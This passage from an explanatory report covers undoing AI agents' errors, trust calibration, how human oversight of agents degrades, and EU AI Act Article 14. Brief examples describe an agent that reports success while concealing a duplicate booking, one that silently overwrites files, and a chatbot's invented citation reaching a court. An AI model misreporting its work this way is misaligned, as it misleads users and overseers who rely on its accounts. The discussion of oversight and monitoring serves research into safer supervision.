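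Researchers have only recently begun to test ways to repair agents' mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. It notes that two well-known tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent's action was correct but not whether a wrong one could be undone. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A test that checked only whether the folder was tidy would count this as a success.

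*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests agents on 50 situations where harm has already happened, such as lost files, exposed personal data or a malicious program still running. People's preferences for the recovery varied with the situation. A scoring model trained on those preferences led to better repairs than a fixed set of criteria.

*SecondChance* uses errors that agents made themselves. It separately scores whether the agent corrects the error, leaves everything else intact, tells the user and completes the task. These scores can easily differ. If an agent discovers that it has booked the wrong nights, books the right ones and reports success, it has completed the task, but the traveller now has two bookings and doesn't know about the first.

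An agent that finds its own mistake can reasonably fix it without asking the user if the repair is simple and reversible, such as moving a file back. If the repair involves deleting something or spending money, the agent should stop, tell the user what happened and propose a solution.

### Repairing a wrong booking

Suppose the traveller has to leave on Sunday, but the agent has booked the Harbour until Monday. It has paid $420 for three nights at $140 each, when the traveller needed only two. Cancelling and booking again for two nights can cost more than keeping the original booking. The table shows the total the traveller would pay under different cancellation terms and current room prices.

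| Cancellation terms | Keep the booking | Cancel and rebook at $140 a night | Cancel and rebook at $165 a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $420 | $280 | $330 |
| One night's charge | $420 | $420 | $470 |
| No refund | $420 | $700 | $750 |

If the hotel gives no refund, an agent that followed the instruction "undo the booking" and then booked the right nights would cost the traveller at least $280 more than one that left the booking alone. The traveller can leave a day early, and can also ask the hotel to remove the last night, which it might do if it can resell the room.

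When cancellation is free, the traveller should normally secure the right room before cancelling the wrong one, or they could end up with neither. If the free-cancellation deadline is minutes away, it may be safer to cancel first. Afterwards, they should check that only the right booking remains and change anything the agent arranged around the wrong date, such as a train home on Monday.

Even if the agent was entirely to blame, the hotel has already charged the traveller's card, so the traveller has to ask for a refund. A saved copy of the approval prompt would help support that request. If the prompt showed two nights and the agent booked three, the error happened after the traveller approved the payment, but if the prompt showed three, the traveller had a chance to catch the mistake.

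### Correcting a conversation

Mistakes in a chat are much easier to correct. If the traveller typed the wrong dates, they can edit the message and get a new reply. Some assistants also let users branch a conversation, which means continuing from an earlier point while keeping the original version. The traveller could compare hotels near the station in one branch and hotels near the old one in another, and abandon either without having to undo anything.

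Editing the chat does not undo what the user did because of a wrong answer. If the assistant wrongly told a traveller that a room had free cancellation, and they booked it, a corrected reply will not change the hotel's terms. The traveller may also have repeated the claim to a colleague, who then booked a room at the same hotel.

A chatbot's mistake can spread beyond the conversation before anyone notices it. In a copyright case brought by music publishers, Anthropic's lawyers used the company's chatbot, and an incorrect citation it created ended up in an expert's report to the court. Fortune (2025) reported that a manual review missed the error. By the time the error came to light, the other side had accused the expert of citing an invented academic report. Deleting the conversation would not have removed the citation from the court record or withdrawn the accusation.

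An assistant that discovers an earlier mistake should therefore give the right answer, say which claim was wrong, and explain what the user may need to do about it. For example, it could tell a traveller, "I was wrong about free cancellation. If you have already booked, check the terms today." If the assistant has saved the false claim to its long-term memory, it needs to correct that too, or the mistake could return in a new conversation.

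## How trust and skill change with use

A traveller whose AI agent once booked the wrong nights will probably check the next booking carefully. After ten bookings without a problem, the same traveller may approve a payment without reading the dates. Either reaction could be a mistake, depending on how reliable the agent is.

### Trust that fits the task

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is on a given task. John Lee and Katrina See developed this idea in a 2004 review of research on automation. If an agent gets 95% of hotel bookings right, a traveller with calibrated trust expects about one booking in 20 to be wrong and can decide how much checking to do. Appropriate reliance is different because it means accepting the correct bookings and rejecting the wrong ones, which the traveller can't do from the error rate alone.

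It is harder to calibrate trust in an agent than in a tool that does one job. An agent may sort hotels perfectly and still struggle with an unusual calendar on the booking page, so watching it search teaches the traveller little about whether it will enter the right dates. Users can also overestimate an agent that is equally reliable at every step. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, someone watching will see almost no mistakes, but it will complete only 82% of 20-step bookings correctly.

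Users also count the errors they miss as successes. If an agent gets 10 bookings in 100 wrong and the traveller notices three, the agent looks 97% reliable. Rare errors are hard to learn about even for someone who notices every one. A traveller who makes ten bookings a year with an agent that is wrong 2% of the time has an 82% chance of seeing no errors all year. The company may then update the model, and the new version may fail in different places.

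Trust can also be too low for a particular task. For example, a traveller who has had one bad experience with a payment may be reluctant to let an agent compare prices.

### What 750 sessions change

The best data on how habits change come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

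Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This supervision by exception could well be a better use of a person's attention than approving every command.

More worryingly, the figures could also mean that experienced users have stopped reviewing actions and interrupt more only because they no longer get a prompt at which to object. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones, however experienced they are. Moving from 20% to 40% automatic sessions would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if no one became better at supervising. The real gap between the two kinds of session is probably smaller, so something else must have contributed. Separate interruption rates for manual and automatic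 sessions would show how much.

In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in only about three turns in 100.

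Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign of deserved trust and the public's rising interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, since the measures differ, but they show that a count of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

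Some of the change may not be due to trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so new users who wanted a different setting had to find it first. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The analysis covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

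Better data could separate skilled supervision from lost vigilance:

| What to measure | If users supervise by exception | If users have stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions when the agent is making a serious mistake | Far more common than in other turns | About as common as in other turns |
| Time from the mistake to the interruption | Short enough to prevent the harm | Often too long |
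| Harmless errors planted as a test | Experienced users catch more of them | Experienced users catch fewer |
| Use of automatic approval | Mostly for work that is easy to reverse | For everything |

Ideally, researchers would follow the same people for months, because comparing new users with experienced ones mixes the effect of practice with other differences between the two groups. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, but this result describes change within one session, not over months.

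The pattern may well not hold for travellers. Programmers can test code and review it before release. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Programmers also get far more practice. A traveller who books ten hotels a year would need 75 years to reach 750 sessions, whereas Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later analysis by Anthropic.

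Mistakes are also easier to undo in most of the work that agents do now. Among nearly a million actions that Claude took through Anthropic's service for developers, almost half involved software engineering and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A habit of stepping in after something goes wrong suits that work much better than it suits booking a non-refundable room.

In the same data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as a task grows longer, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, people are less involved in the work where they would find it hardest to judge what went wrong.

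### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system can do alone, the less its operator practises the work or follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues, who summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", argue that the same is true of AI agents.

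A traveller who has delegated every booking for two years may not know that a site now adds a cleaning fee on its last page. If the agent gets stuck on that page, the traveller has to take over at the point they understand least. They are also out of practice, because the agent has done all the easy bookings they could have learned from.

The argument combines several kinds of loss that need different remedies. People can lose a skill through lack of practice, lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on) because the agent has been doing the work, or get bored and stop looking. A rest might help someone who is tired, for example, but not someone who never learned to read a contract.

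Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight" of agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and some assumed that the agent would do what its plan said. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the tests miss a fault or the agent departs from the plan. They don't show that the developers have lost any skill, since a highly skilled developer with a deadline might do the same.

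Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make users even less likely to check the agents' work carefully. The loop is plausible, given that people prefer sycophantic advice, but it remains a hypothesis about agents. A company could interrupt it by measuring success with something other than approval.

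The evidence cited for lost ability varies in quality. One study measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model and found reduced connectivity between brain regions. Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate, co-wrote the study. Lower connectivity suggests that people worked differently when they had help, but it doesn't measure how well they would later write alone, which has to be tested without the model.

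### What happened to the endoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Two studies measured how well doctors found growths without the software, before and after they had worked with it.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third of them with AI |
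| Timing of the later test | While the doctors were using AI for other examinations | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| Detection rate in the later test | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |

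In the Polish study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before four centres introduced the software with the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and sex. HMP Global Learning Network quotes their cautious conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in examinations without it.

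*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. It points out that the Polish researchers did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes the Norwegian trial, which found no lasting loss of skill. The less experienced doctors had a higher detection rate while the software was on (39.5%), but after adjustment their rate without it was about the same as before. Among the experienced doctors, three did better after the AI was removed and three did worse, roughly what chance would produce.

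The difference in timing could explain why the two results differ. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skills may decline while doctors have regular access to the software and recover after that access ends. They mention earlier research in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. If that is the cause, the doctors in Poland may have got into the habit of looking less widely, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

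However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

The findings of these studies may not carry over directly to agents, because the doctors still moved the camera and examined the bowel themselves, whereas an agent can take over a whole task. That gives its user less practice and might lead to a larger loss of skill, but neither study tested this. The Polish result is a good reason to measure people's unaided performance after they start using agents, though the Norwegian result suggests that any decline might not be permanent.

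### Automated checks and skills worth losing

Perhaps tired people shouldn't be approving an AI's actions at all. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that such a check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

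Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend automating checks that don't require judgement, so that people can save their attention for those that do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about matters that require judgement, such as choices that depend on the user's preferences. Someone also has to notice when an automated check is itself failing, but only the people who maintain it need the expertise to do so.

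Another reply is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge the results of search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorize actions during a task they may not be following. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Anthropic's figures show people changing how they supervise an agent within months, so people can adapt, but the figures don't show whether they adapt well.

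Some skills aren't worth keeping. A traveller loses nothing important by forgetting where to find the price filter on a booking site. They do need to remember how to recognize a bad booking, for instance by looking for the cancellation terms. Checking a hotel's dates takes much less skill than finding the hotel, so a traveller can forget how to search and still supervise the assistant competently.

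In other work, checking a result takes almost the same expertise as producing it. A lawyer who no longer knows how to draft a contract may not notice that an agent has left out an important clause. Keeping people in practice matters most in this kind of work, especially where a person would have to finish the task alone if the agent failed.

### Friction, practice and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies for product designers and employers. They drew them from research on automation, psychology and interface design, but did not test them together as a programme. Some of the main remedies have stronger support than others.

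| Remedy | Example | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-placed friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Experiments with AI advice, in which it reduced overreliance | Takes time, and users may dislike it |
| Practice without the system | An accountant does one month's accounts by hand | Mostly the argument that unused skills decline | Slower work during practice |
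| Rotation | Reviewers alternate between overseeing an agent and doing the task | Research on monitoring older automated systems | Needs several trained people |
| Enforced breaks | Reviewers stop at set intervals | Laboratory research on sustained attention | The agent waits, or someone else takes over |
| Planted errors | A reviewer occasionally sees a harmless wrong payment | Long use in airport baggage screening | Feels like surveillance if managers use the results to judge staff |

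Friction has the most direct support, from the experiments on cognitive forcing functions described earlier. Those experiments mostly concerned single decisions, but an agent's user may face dozens in an hour, and too much friction would then cause the same fatigue as too many approval prompts. One good place for friction is a choice between two real options. Asking a traveller to pick between the cheaper room and the refundable one, instead of showing only "Approve", makes them think about the difference.

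The case for practising without the system depends on whether skills decline and whether practice restores them. The Norwegian trial is weak, indirect evidence of recovery, since the doctors performed at their earlier level after working without the software. But it didn't establish that their skills had declined, and nobody compared doctors who practised with doctors who did not. An organization could cheaply test whether practice helps by having half of its reviewers do one task in ten by hand, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

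Rotation can help by giving people a rest from monitoring and by returning them to the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who supervised automated systems and groups of unmanned vehicles. People who supervise agents probably feel similar boredom, but reading an agent's long explanations differs from watching instruments, so the best interval between rotations could be quite different.

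Planted errors measure oversight more than they improve it. In airport screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reports them. Anthropic's dangerous commands worked in much the same way. An employer can take a missed error as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training. The errors have to resemble real ones to be useful, since a reviewer who can spot a $42,000 hotel bill may still miss a charge for an extra night.

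Most of these remedies depend on an employer to organise them. Someone booking their own travel has no colleagues to rotate with and is unlikely to schedule practice bookings. Private users therefore rely much more on the product, which could, for example, warn them when an update has changed how the agent behaves.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The classification depends on what a system is for, so an agent that books hotels would not normally qualify, but one that an employer uses to sort job applications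 could.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment. For AI in regulated products, the regulation postponed it to 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the new dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

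Once the rule applies, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
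- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The law does not require a person to approve every action. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and either the provider or the organization using the system can implement them. This allows supervision by exception and automated checks. Anthropic supports this flexibility, arguing that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also benefits from lighter rules because it sells agents.

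The AI Act's reference to automation bias is unusual, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives a legal analysis of it. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. This is a modest demand, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a bad decision at the end of a long shift. The abilities listed in the Act do not include catching a minimum share of errors, though a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of this when deciding whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

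Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Before an organization acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person catches 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would catch 51%. But the same confident result may mislead both people, and the second check would then add much less.
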